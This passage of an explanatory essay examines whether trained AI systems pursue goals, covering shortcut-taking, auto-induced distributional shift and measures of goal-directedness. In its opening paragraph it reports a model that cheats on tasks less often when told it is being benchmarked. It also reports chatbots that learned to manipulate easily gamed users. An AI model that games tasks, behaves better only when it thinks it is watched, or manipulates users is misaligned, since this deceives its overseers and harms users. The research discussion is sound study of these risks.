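The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are reportedly far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*), but this may be partly because they recognize that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs in one environment, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls these results very tentative.

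### Learners that shift their own data

Training can also exploit a learner's influence on its future data, even if the learner is too simple to pursue a goal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when this happens. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices.

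| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner is a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The training algorithm counts only the current reward, so the learner should defect.

With ordinary training, learners almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many learners in large populations now cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Learners that had cooperated earlier now had better conditions, so the outer loop copied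 them. Larger populations and shorter intervals strengthened the effect.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop acted after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. Without an outer loop, Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

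In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next round easier. Again, ordinary training led the learner to predict zero, while the outer loop often favored predictions above 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented both effects by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This resembles the earlier finding that helping spreads only if enough of the benefit goes to relatives. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more.

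These learners were tiny, but later work found related behavior in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots could learn to manipulate users whose feedback was easy to game, even when such users were a very small minority.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how well a given utility function explains a system's behavior. They first predict what a system would do if it pursued that utility with some level of competence β, by giving each action a probability proportional to

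e^(β × expected utility).

They then choose the β that best predicts the observed actions. The score is the average log probability of those actions under this β, minus the same average under random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The score is

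0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because minimizing a utility counts as being just as goal-directed as maximizing it.

Applying the measure requires specifying the system's decisions and either a utility function or a set of functions to search. It also requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, because records of past behavior are not enough. The choice of outcomes matters too, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest score for a utility that rewards its own actions. Measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

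The score also depends on the situations tested. Suppose the agent that learned to run right can go left or right, and the coin is always on the right. It scores 0.69 both for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end. If the coin is on the left in half of the tests and the agent still goes right every time, its score for the coin falls to 0, while its score for the right-hand end stays at 0.69.

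A low score may also just reflect poor ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow. If random actions would score 20 points, full use of its abilities would score 80, and the system scores 50, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how researchers describe the goal. For example, the same behavior may fit both the goal of winning a tennis match and the goal of winning by a certain margin. This is a good reason not to treat a score as proof of a unique goal, but researchers can still test two specific goals against each other in situations where those goals require different actions.

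Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instructed a language model to reach a goal square on a grid and studied both its behavior and its internal activity. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, and it fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But it also picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs. The researchers could partly reconstruct a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the model's own position and the goal. Such a map helps explain how the model finds the square, but the experiment does not show what the model would pursue without instructions, because the instructions supplied the goal.

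### What an observer would have to check

Before saying that a trained system maximizes X, an observer would have to check that:

1. X is an outcome that the observer defined in advance, and not just a description of the system's own actions.
2. The system follows X in situations where X and other goals that would have earned the same reward call for different actions. If X is the grader's approval, for example, the observer has to change what the grader rewards.
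3. The system finds another way to achieve X when the observer blocks the usual one.
4. The system behaves the same way when nothing suggests that it is being tested.
5. The system achieves as much of X as its abilities allow, even at the expense of other things it seems to pursue. If it doesn't, it may pursue X without maximizing it.

The training score is an obvious candidate for X, but it has to pass the same checks as any other.
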